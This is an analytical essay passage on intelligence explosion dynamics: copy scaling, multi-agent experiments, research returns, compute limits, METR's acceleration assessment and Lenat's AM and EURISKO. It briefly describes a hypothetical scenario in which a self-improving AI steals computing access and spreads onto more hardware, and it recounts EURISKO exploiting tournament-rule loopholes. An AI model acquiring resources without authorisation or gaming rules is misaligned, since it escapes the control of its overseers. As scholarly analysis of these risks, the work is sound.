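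| λ | 10,000 copies do the work of | Time for the copies | Time for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Under four days | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 year | About 32 years |
| 0.3 | About 16 | About six years | About 126 years |

When λ is low, most of the copies are wasted. Halving the time again takes four times as many copies if λ is 0.5, and ten times as many if it is 0.3. But an AI that thinks twice as fast finishes in half the time whatever λ is, as long as it doesn't have to wait for experiments.

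A low λ slows people down as well as copies. The copies finish 100 times sooner than the people if λ is 1, and still 20 times sooner if it is 0.3. A low λ is also awkward for supporters of the organisation argument, because at 0.3 a thousand people do the work of only eight, and it is then hard to explain why the community matters so much.

The table assumes that λ is the same for copies as for people. Yudkowsky thought it would be higher for copies.

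### Whether copies would cooperate better than people

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky wrote that human science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. Far more scientists worked after 1970 than before, yet he saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admitted that he knew most fields only from a great distance.

What this means for copies depends on the cause. Yudkowsky accepted that if each discovery has to wait for an earlier one, or if problems become harder as fast as fields hire people, an AI that spread onto more hardware would do little better than a growing human profession.

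But he thought the main causes lay in people and their institutions. Scientists have to explain their ideas in speech and writing, and each new scientist needs years of schooling. Old theories may survive until their supporters retire. He also wondered why a company of ten people often seems as inventive as one of ten thousand, and guessed that an organisation has room for only a few "heroes", so other talented people in it stop trying. He did not find this explanation very convincing. Exact copying would spare a group of AIs some of these problems.

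Yudkowsky used Kasparov's chess game against the world to illustrate the point. The world team played far better than its best individual members could have, but a player who had analysed a position carefully could not copy that state of mind into a hundred teammates. He later weakened the example by noting that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, while the team could not read his thoughts.

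Research on human teams gives the critics some support. In a 2007 paper in *Science*, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined several decades of scientific papers and patents. They found that teams were replacing lone authors in almost every field, and that other researchers cited the teams' work more often.

Jones argues that teams grow because one person can learn only so much in a career. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to study longer or specialise more narrowly before they can add to it, and narrow specialists need partners. He calls this the burden of knowledge. An AI that could master several specialities would need fewer colleagues, so the growth of human teams doesn't show that the work itself requires many minds.

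In a 2019 paper, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans found that small teams more often produced disruptive work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. They counted a paper as disruptive if later authors tended to cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on. This suggests that λ is lower for new ideas than for development, although small teams may choose different problems. A seed AI would need both kinds of work, and extra copies might help much more with development than with new ideas.

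### Shared blind spots and missing knowledge

A reader who commented on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* imagined copies of one agent searching the scientific literature. Each copy takes one page of search results and follows up whatever looks interesting. Because the copies have the same interests, they will often read the same papers. A central list of what each copy is reading would prevent most of this duplication.

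The reader's other objection, that copies would all dismiss the same lines of research, is harder to answer. It applies Hall's point about varied assumptions to copies. The reader suggested that "a billion einsteins might ignore quantum physics". The real Einstein helped to found quantum theory but later rejected its standard interpretation, so a billion copies of him might have started work on the theory but refused to complete it.

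However, copies do not have to stay identical. Another comment on *AGIs as collectives* lists ways in which related AIs can differ. They may have the same neural network but different memories, networks that developed separately from a common ancestor, the same design but different training, or different designs altogether. Copying an agent and giving the copy new memories takes few resources. Deeper differences require more, and training a new network from scratch may take as many resources as training the original.

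Specialists also need knowledge, which copying alone does not provide. Suppose the project needs 50 specialities, and a person takes five years to learn each one from books. Fifty copies working at ten times human speed could each learn one in six months. The project could then run 200 copies of each specialist to make up its 10,000 workers. In a human organisation, every new recruit has to spend the five years learning, so the copies have a large advantage here.

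But the advantage depends on the knowledge being in books. Yudkowsky himself suggested that real scientific skill may pass from expert to student in a few rare lineages, and that nobody knows how to write it down. He offered this as one possible reason training more PhDs does not produce proportionately more science. If he is right, an AI would have to work alongside those experts or rediscover their skill by trial and error.

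### One AI agent against several

Researchers can use language models to test teams of AIs directly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. Each agent was a language model that worked in steps, using tools and reacting to the results. The members of an "independent" team never communicated, and the system simply joined their answers. A "centralised" team had a leader that divided the work and checked it. The members of a "decentralised" team debated one another. A "hybrid" team had a leader, but its members could also talk to each other.

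The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave teams and single agents the same instructions and tools, and about the same total computing budget. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+81%) | +57% |
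| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9%) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (+6%) | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (+2%) | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2%) | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39%) | −70% |

The financial tasks divided naturally. One agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the leader then combined their findings. In Minecraft, making an object might require looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object, in that order. A team assigned one member to research the recipe, which took a single search, and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

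On average across all the tasks, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. When a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of a task's problems, extra agents usually made the results worse, though the office tasks were a small exception.

Much of the disadvantage came from coordination. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. At that rate, ten agents would need about 157 turns, or 22 times as many as one agent. The largest teams they tried had nine members, so the curve is a poor guide to what 10,000 copies would do.

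Teams did have one of the benefits Hall expected from colleagues. Teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made slightly more. There was less support for the value of variety. In 13 trials of mixed teams on the web task, those with a leader did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while those without a leader did 2 points better. But finding a fact on the web doesn't depend much on having unusual assumptions, so this is weak evidence about research.

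*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions whose answers depend on several linked facts. Across three model families and five team designs, a single agent matched or beat a team with the same reasoning budget, unless something kept it from making good use of the text it had to work with. The paper attributes many of the gains previously reported for teams to extra computation. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that, for agents that serve users, the burden of proof lies with anyone who proposes a team.

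These experiments show only whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of computation. The copying reply is broader, because a seed AI that copied itself onto new machines would have more computation to use. Extra copies could be worth running even if each one did much less than the original.

The main study also used 2025 models on fairly short tasks, and its agents communicated in words. A written message omits much of what the sender has worked out, and Kim and colleagues suggest that models able to share their internal states directly might behave differently. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes another approach, in which agents post unfinished work to a shared hub without having to go through a central planner.

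The results count against the critics, because an organisation was often no better than one agent with the same resources, and against the copying reply, because making more agents often did harm. Designing an AI includes both tasks that can be divided among agents and tasks that may be better done by one. For example, a thousand agents can each test a different setting of a training procedure, but working out why all the tests failed may be work for a single agent.

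### The port of Bun

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun in July 2026 shows how much one person can now do with many AI workers. Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. He used about 50 AI workflows to translate 535,496 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day.

Translating code suits a large group of agents unusually well. The old code specifies what the new code must do, so the agents don't have to agree on a design. They can translate many parts separately and run the existing tests to find mistakes. A group inventing a better AI has no original to copy and no quick test for general intelligence. A promising method may also do worse than the old one until somebody has spent months improving it.

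The port therefore shows that some very large jobs divide well, but it provides little evidence about λ for research. It also started from years of human design work, and a human engineer directed it.

### Whether the gains would stay in one project

Even if copies worked well together, the project that owned them might not pull ahead of everyone else. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that although knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the most advanced country doesn't keep getting further ahead because other countries can use its discoveries. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, because China could easily adopt what others had already discovered. Our ancestors, by contrast, became much more intelligent than chimpanzees because better genes for brains did not spread from one species to the other.

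Yudkowsky described two extreme forms of intelligence explosion. In a local explosion, a few secretive projects build AIs so different that an improvement to one is useless to the others. The first AI to find a self-sustaining series of improvements spreads onto more hardware, still acts as a single whole, and outpaces its rivals. In a global explosion, many similar AIs trade improvements, and an inventor gains more by selling an idea than by hiding it. In this scenario, a very large AI also has to split into parts with their own goals, because information cannot move through it fast enough.

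Copying could give one project some of the advantages of both sharing and secrecy. Its copies could exchange improvements freely, because they all have the same design, without outsiders learning anything. That would partly answer Hanson's objection that a secretive company like UberTool loses the help of its customers. But if millions of AIs outside the project were sharing their work, 10,000 copies inside it might still fall behind. The copies might also develop conflicting goals as they specialised.

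Yudkowsky thought the local version more likely, mainly because he expected very large returns from self-improvement. But chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code, and this made him take the global version more seriously.

### A social intelligence explosion

Some researchers now expect the next intelligence explosion to come from a society of AIs and people. In notes that the blog Marginal Revolution published in December 2025, Séb Krier wrote that most innovations come from cooperation and competition, and that people overrate individual intelligence. He pointed out that a "single genius model" has limited computing power and can consider only a limited amount of text at once, but added that smarter agents would still help.

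Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, calling the idea of one mind raising itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds, such as language, writing and government. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their part in the wider economy, but the system worked anyway. Evans and his colleagues expect the next leap to involve eight billion people and, eventually, trillions of AI agents. Evans also co-wrote the 2019 study of team size.

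So far this agrees with Hall and Chiang. But the same essay describes how one agent could produce its own society. An agent with a hard problem can start new copies of itself, give them different parts of the work and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck can start another group of copies below it.

Evans and colleagues find a kind of society even within a single model. They report that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, solve hard problems by simulating a discussion in which participants with different viewpoints question and correct one another. Models start doing this when training rewards them only for correct answers. The researchers deliberately strengthened the discussion and concluded that it contributes to the models' greater accuracy.

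This finding helps defenders of seed AI more than it helps their critics. If one network can produce several viewpoints and benefit from their disagreements, a single program can provide part of the division of labour by itself. But the viewpoints all come from the same training, so they may share an assumption that an outsider would question.

The social view therefore accepts the critics' premise that large advances take many cooperating minds. The critics' conclusion that a lone program must stall follows only if those minds have to come from outside the program. Evans and colleagues expect people and many different AIs to take part, but their account of copying would also fit a society that belonged entirely to one laboratory. The copies in that society would have to differ enough to do the work of independent colleagues. Neither the team experiments nor the Bun port tested whether copies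 can do this in open-ended research, because both gave the agents problems whose answers someone already knew how to check.

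## How far repeated improvement can go

Even a program that does the work of a whole community will stop improving if the gains from each round are too small to start the next. A compiler that compiles itself shows this. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that it can compile its own source code. Suppose they add a technique for making programs run faster. The old compiler compiles the new source code into a version that contains the technique but runs slowly, because the old compiler could not apply it. This slow version then compiles the same source code and produces a fast version. A third round changes nothing, because the slow and fast versions follow the same instructions and so give the same output for the same input.

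The compiler becomes faster once, but it gains no new techniques, and running faster doesn't help it find any. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) expects something similar from a language-model agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold, the ordinary code that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure to follow. He thinks the agent might make some improvements but would be very unlikely to take off while the model stayed the same. A seed AI could rewrite everything, so nothing forces it to stop after one round, and how far it gets depends on how quickly its gains shrink.

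### How the gains add up

If each gain is k times the last, the total gain has a ceiling only when k is below 1, and that ceiling is the first gain divided by (1 − k). A program that starts at 100 and first gains 20 points levels off at 140 if k is 0.5, at 300 if k is 0.9, and at 2,100 if k is 0.99. The claim that a lone program will stall near its starting point therefore requires k to be well below 1, because at 0.99 the program still reaches 21 times its starting level.

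In practice, k may change from one round to the next. Suppose the nth gain is 20/n, so that the gains are 20, 10, 6.7, 5 and so on. They shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The program keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Its first 100 points take 83 rounds, and the next 100 take more than 12,000.

Ord lists several possible ceilings on repeated improvement. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data could each impose a lower ceiling. The lowest ceiling might come from the program that starts the process, and the stalling claim depends on this possibility.

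### How fast the gains come

The returns to research, r, are the number of times capability doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research, so the effort put in each year grows in proportion to their capability. If r is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple for capability to double, so each doubling takes four times as much work as the last. But the AIs work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes only twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

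The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

An r below 1 slows growth but does not cap it. Even when r is 0.5, capability rises by the same amount every year indefinitely. A high r does not rule out a ceiling either, since a program might go through five doublings quickly and then reach the limit of its hardware. Evidence that research is getting harder usually concerns speed, so a critic needs a further argument to show that progress will end.

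Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, gives an example of how a machine's intelligence could grow slowly without reaching a ceiling. In chess, extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If designing machines is similar, a machine's rate of improvement might rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence would then grow barely faster than linearly, which would refute Good's claim that an explosion "unquestionably" follows from the first ultraintelligent machine.

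The shape of an improvement curve also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo, the usual rating system. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. For a seed AI, the most relevant measure is how much useful research it can do, which is much harder to score than a chess game.

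### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* compares the growth of intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Yudkowsky calls the growth a "fizzle" if k is below 1, "combustion" if it is slightly above 1, and an "explosion" if it is much higher. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because it relied on a small share of neutrons that atoms released after a delay. If the immediate neutrons had been enough to bring k to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on the length of each cycle as well as on k.

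Yudkowsky also sets out the argument that repeated self-improvement would fizzle out. In many computing problems, steady gains in performance require exponentially more work. Suppose a program's gain equals the natural logarithm of the units of work it has done. After 1,000 units, it has gained 6.9. If that gain lets it do 6.9 more units of work, it gains less than 0.01 more.

Yudkowsky thought human evolution was evidence against the idea that each gain in intelligence requires exponentially more effort. Homo sapiens did not take ten times as long to evolve from Homo erectus as Homo erectus took to evolve from Australopithecus, so later gains apparently did not require exponentially more natural selection. He expected an AI to improve much faster than people have because, unlike people, it could use its discoveries to redesign its own mind.

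In his explosion scenario, the quickest improvements come first. The AI rewrites its software and buys or steals access to more computers, without waiting for a new chip factory. By the time these gains run out, it is clever enough to design molecular machinery that can make faster processors. The scenario depends on the quick gains lasting that long, because otherwise the AI has to wait for new chips.

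The evolutionary argument is weaker than the point about reinvestment. Yudkowsky called his comparison of the three species "incredibly oversimplified". Elapsed time is a poor measure of selection, which also depends on the size of the population and on how much intelligence helped its members survive. The argument also relies on a single lineage, as does his comparison of people with chimpanzees. Reinvestment is a real advantage for an AI, but that doesn't establish how large the returns will be.

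### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours. At 2 per cent growth a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. In Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that predicting such unusual growth requires very strong evidence.

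Past growth is not enough to show that growth will continue, because a curve can fit a long stretch of history and still be badly wrong about what follows. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites instead levels off at about 11 billion by 2100. Population growth slowed for reasons specific to population, so the slowdown does not show that AI progress will slow too.

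Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, between 1971 and 2014, but they had to greatly increase their research effort because its productivity fell eighteen-fold.

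However, falling research productivity does not by itself imply that r is below 1. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, which makes r about 5. If research effort had doubled every time chip capacity did, progress would have accelerated sharply, even though ideas were getting harder to find. We can't simply apply this value of r to a seed AI, because twice as many transistors do not make an AI twice as good at research.

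### Ord's analysis of each round

Bostrom's model reaches infinity in a finite time, and so does the model behind the table when r is above 1. Ord proves that growth in separate rounds can do this only if the gains add up without limit and the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. A program could improve a millionfold in every round, but if no round takes less than a week, its capability will still be finite on any given date. By contrast, a program whose gains shrink as 20/n, where n is the number of the round, would reach infinite capability if its rounds shortened fast enough.

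Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds of improvement could become arbitrarily short in practice. An AI might redesign its scaffold in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making process takes decades. The fast rounds improve only a small part of what makes an AI better, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if the rest stays the same.

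A minimum doubling time matters less for a limited rise in capability than for an infinite one. Suppose that r is 2 and no doubling can take less than three months. The minimum slows the program only after the fifth doubling, so all ten doublings take about 4 years instead of 3.3. The program's capability never becomes infinite, but it still grows a thousandfold.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Growth would start at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AIs shorten each round of improvement. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would continue at a high but steady percentage rate, and finally level off. He adds that progress could be dangerous even without this acceleration, because a tenfold speed-up alone would fit a decade of progress into a year.

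His analysis also implies that strong returns today may weaken later, and that weak returns may improve after a new discovery. Short-term measurements are therefore evidence about the next few rounds, but they cannot settle whether the whole process will explode or stall.

### Whether thought has to wait for experiments

An AI improving its own design has to test its ideas, and many of those tests involve training another AI, which faster thinking does not shorten. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models. The rest went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

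The need for experiments limits a seed AI less if thought can replace some of them. If every idea needs a test of the same size, a program that thinks ten times as fast just builds up a longer queue of untested ideas. But a better researcher might discard bad ideas before testing them, or learn from a small experiment what others learn only from a large one.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for computing power by looking at how the companies' use of each changed with their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether experiments must become larger as the models do. If they must, a fixed stock of computers will allow fewer and fewer useful experiments.

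There is better evidence that some improvements help only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Hans Gundlach and others about pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. Better methods reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but by only 1.5 for small ones. A laboratory that stopped adding computers might therefore find that its new ideas helped less than before.

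An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models an extreme case in which computing power limits the gains from better algorithms. Capability is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality counts only up to the number of units of computing power. With 10 units, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the laboratory then doubles its computing power to 20 units, capability rises to 400. In this model, an AI that only rewrites its software eventually stops becoming more capable.

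An AI could also try to remove the limit. Yudkowsky points out that an intelligent agent looks for a way round an obstacle, unlike a pile of uranium, which does not resist when someone inserts a rod to slow the reaction. The AI might design cheaper experiments or earn money to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include the second route in one of their models, where revenue from better AI pays for computing power and data. But a program that buys chips depends on the factories that make them, so it avoids the limit by relying on the wider economy, much as the organisation argument predicts.

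### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress could now accelerate without more human researchers or more computing power. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Their calculation has three parts:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. (A given rise in effort brings an equal percentage rise in efficiency.)
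2. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the index.
3. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by more than 1 per cent. A full point must therefore add about 15 per cent.

They then compared this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At the start of that period, the benefit of AI to programmers was not clearly above zero. Later, Anthropic's engineers said that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the 15 per cent threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, and because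 engineers' labour is only one part of research.

But an average can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points made research 1.3 times as productive and the next eight made it another 3.1 times as productive. The total gain would still be fourfold, but each of the last eight points would have raised productivity by 15 per cent, enough to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

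The estimate of r is also shaky. It comes from comparing a rate of algorithmic progress from a 2024 paper with growth in staff and computing power, and it leaves out the computing power laboratories use to run AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than algorithms are improving, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

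Even if the feedback became strong enough, it might produce only a temporary spurt. For example, if a program already uses half of its chips' capacity, AI can at most double the program's speed by making it use the chips more efficiently. AI might also improve quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as optimising code, without becoming much better at choosing which problems to study.

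In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimated that the present feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham's calculation, 9 per cent would have to rise by a factor of only about 1.7. The difference is less surprising given that Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence of how much a more capable model adds to research. Naam also warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

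In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the blogger Noah Smith summarises Naam's reasons: AI could automate only short pieces of research, each further advance took more money and computing power, and progress had not yet accelerated. Smith also reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Unlike Naam, they found that progress had sped up, but each unit of it took more resources than the last.

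Newer evidence has weakened Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems and employs Cunningham and Whitfill, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up.

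METR also looked for limits that might soon stop further gains. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

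Some readers thought computing power explained more of the progress. *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, but the computers that run experiments could still have contributed.

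AI assistance can speed up research without making progress self-sustaining. If it doubles the speed once and later models add no more, progress continues at the new speed. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this distinction with a number that works like k. It compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder that research has become. Adding computers or staff can speed up progress without changing this number. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, then fall below 1 again as the remaining problems become harder.

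Burtsev extended the model to several laboratories that learn from one another. To take invented numbers, suppose that every improvement at either of two laboratories leads to a further improvement 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and another 0.4 times as large at its rival. A laboratory working alone that starts with a gain of 10 points gains about 33 in total and then stalls. If the two learn from each other, the same 10 points lead to a combined gain of 11 in the next round, then 12.1, and so on without limit. Nobody has measured how much laboratories gain from one another, but the example shows that a group of laboratories could keep improving even if each of them would stall alone.

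## What self-modifying programs have achieved

Cunningham and colleagues looked for feedback in a whole laboratory, including its staff and computers. A seed AI would need the same feedback inside one program. Since the 1970s, researchers have built several programs that rewrite part of themselves, and their records show how far each one got before it needed human help again.

### AM and its fixed rules

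Douglas Lenat wrote AM (Automated Mathematician) for his doctorate at Stanford University. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for examples of a new concept. Another was to try a more general version of any concept that had few examples. AM used others to score how interesting each new concept was, and it worked on the concepts that scored highest.

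*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how AM went from sets to numbers, and then to addition and multiplication. One of its heuristics was to study the inverse of an interesting operation, which led it from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

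After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. AM could add concepts but could not change its heuristics, which Lenat had written for sets rather than numbers. He added a few new heuristics by hand, which raised the share slightly.

### How EURISKO rewrote its rules

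Lenat began work on EURISKO in 1976 and designed it to revise its own heuristics. It stored each concept as a set of labelled "slots", one of which held a score for the concept's worth, up to 1,000. It stored heuristics the same way, so a heuristic that modified concepts could also modify other heuristics.

Lenat (1983) describes one change that EURISKO made to its own heuristics. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to generalise anything that often succeeded. H12 began with a quick test of whether it might apply, which required several conditions to hold at once. EURISKO made a version that required only one of them. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was relevant no more often than before, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake and recorded how well they worked. One surviving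 rule was against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. EURISKO had therefore improved the way it would make later changes, as recursive self-improvement requires.

EURISKO was slow to find valuable new heuristics. In mathematics, it ran for about 500 hours, examined a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, or one for every 45 hours. None was a powerful new rule about sets or numbers.

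EURISKO could also edit some of its own code. It found that one test for equality was faster than another and substituted it throughout. A few substitutions helped, but most introduced faults. Lenat let EURISKO revise even the procedure that chose its next task, and every change it made to that procedure caused a fault.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO had its best-known success in Traveller, a war game about fleets of spaceships. Each tournament player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, and the rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Players had to choose about 50 features for each ship, such as armour, fuel and weapons. Fleet design usually decided a battle and tactics mattered little, so a program could test a fleet by simulation.

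Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to those most other players would bring. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle, compared the winner with the loser, and turned the differences into rules for designing the next fleet. According to Johnson, it simulated about 10,000 battles. Lenat said it ran for a total of 1,300 hours.

The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of its ships and 5 of the opponent's 20. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. The fleet won the 1981 tournament, although Lenat had never played the game.

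The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. EURISKO won again, this time mostly with fast, unarmoured ships. Many of its old designs were now useless or illegal, but some of its general rules still worked, such as choosing a value near an extreme but not at it. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stopped competing.

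Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to real ships.

Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won alone. After every 12 hours or so of running, he read the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked, or about a hundred interventions over 1,300 hours. EURISKO produced all the unusual designs, but Lenat recognised the value of some that the program had missed, and he removed errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

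The wins also do not show how much EURISKO gained by rewriting its heuristics. To find out, Lenat would have had to run the same simulator with the heuristics fixed, but he reported no such test for Traveller. The closest test was a simulation of biological evolution, in which the animals hardly improved while their mutations were random but improved quickly once EURISKO guided the mutations with heuristics it had learned.

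### Why the two programs ran out of steam

Lenat first thought that AM had stalled because it could not invent new heuristics. But when he applied AM's methods to heuristics, the results were almost always useless, so he had to ask why the same methods had worked in mathematics. In the 1984 paper *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown found much of the answer in representation, the form in which a program stores its concepts.

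AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, the language Lenat used to write AM. The program for "set of sets" checks that something is a set whose members are all sets. If we replace "set" with "list" throughout, we get a program for "list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to a short definition often produces another meaningful one.

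As AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and simple changes to them seldom produced anything meaningful. Heuristics were harder to modify from the start, because many had conditions or actions more than a page long. Over six years, Lenat divided them among dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. EURISKO then began to produce useful heuristics. It also learned to define new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics, but within a notation that Lenat had largely redesigned for it.

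On this account, a self-improving program does well while its makers' notation fits the problem and slows down when its discoveries no longer fit that notation. This supports the claim that self-improving programs stall, at least for those that cannot devise a better notation. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended AI, adds that much of AM's apparent creativity came from the notation, and recommends testing such claims by removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

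Ken Haase, who rebuilt parts of both programs at MIT, found a more specific fault in AM. In *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), he argued that a discovery program can continue only if it can use its new concepts to make further ones. AM had reached numbers through a heuristic called CANONIZE, which replaced each item in a collection with the same mark, so any collection of five things became five identical marks. Lenat named the results "numbers". But CANONIZE worked by detecting simple differences between lists, such as the order of their contents. A row of identical marks had too little structure for this, so AM used one of its most productive heuristics only once.

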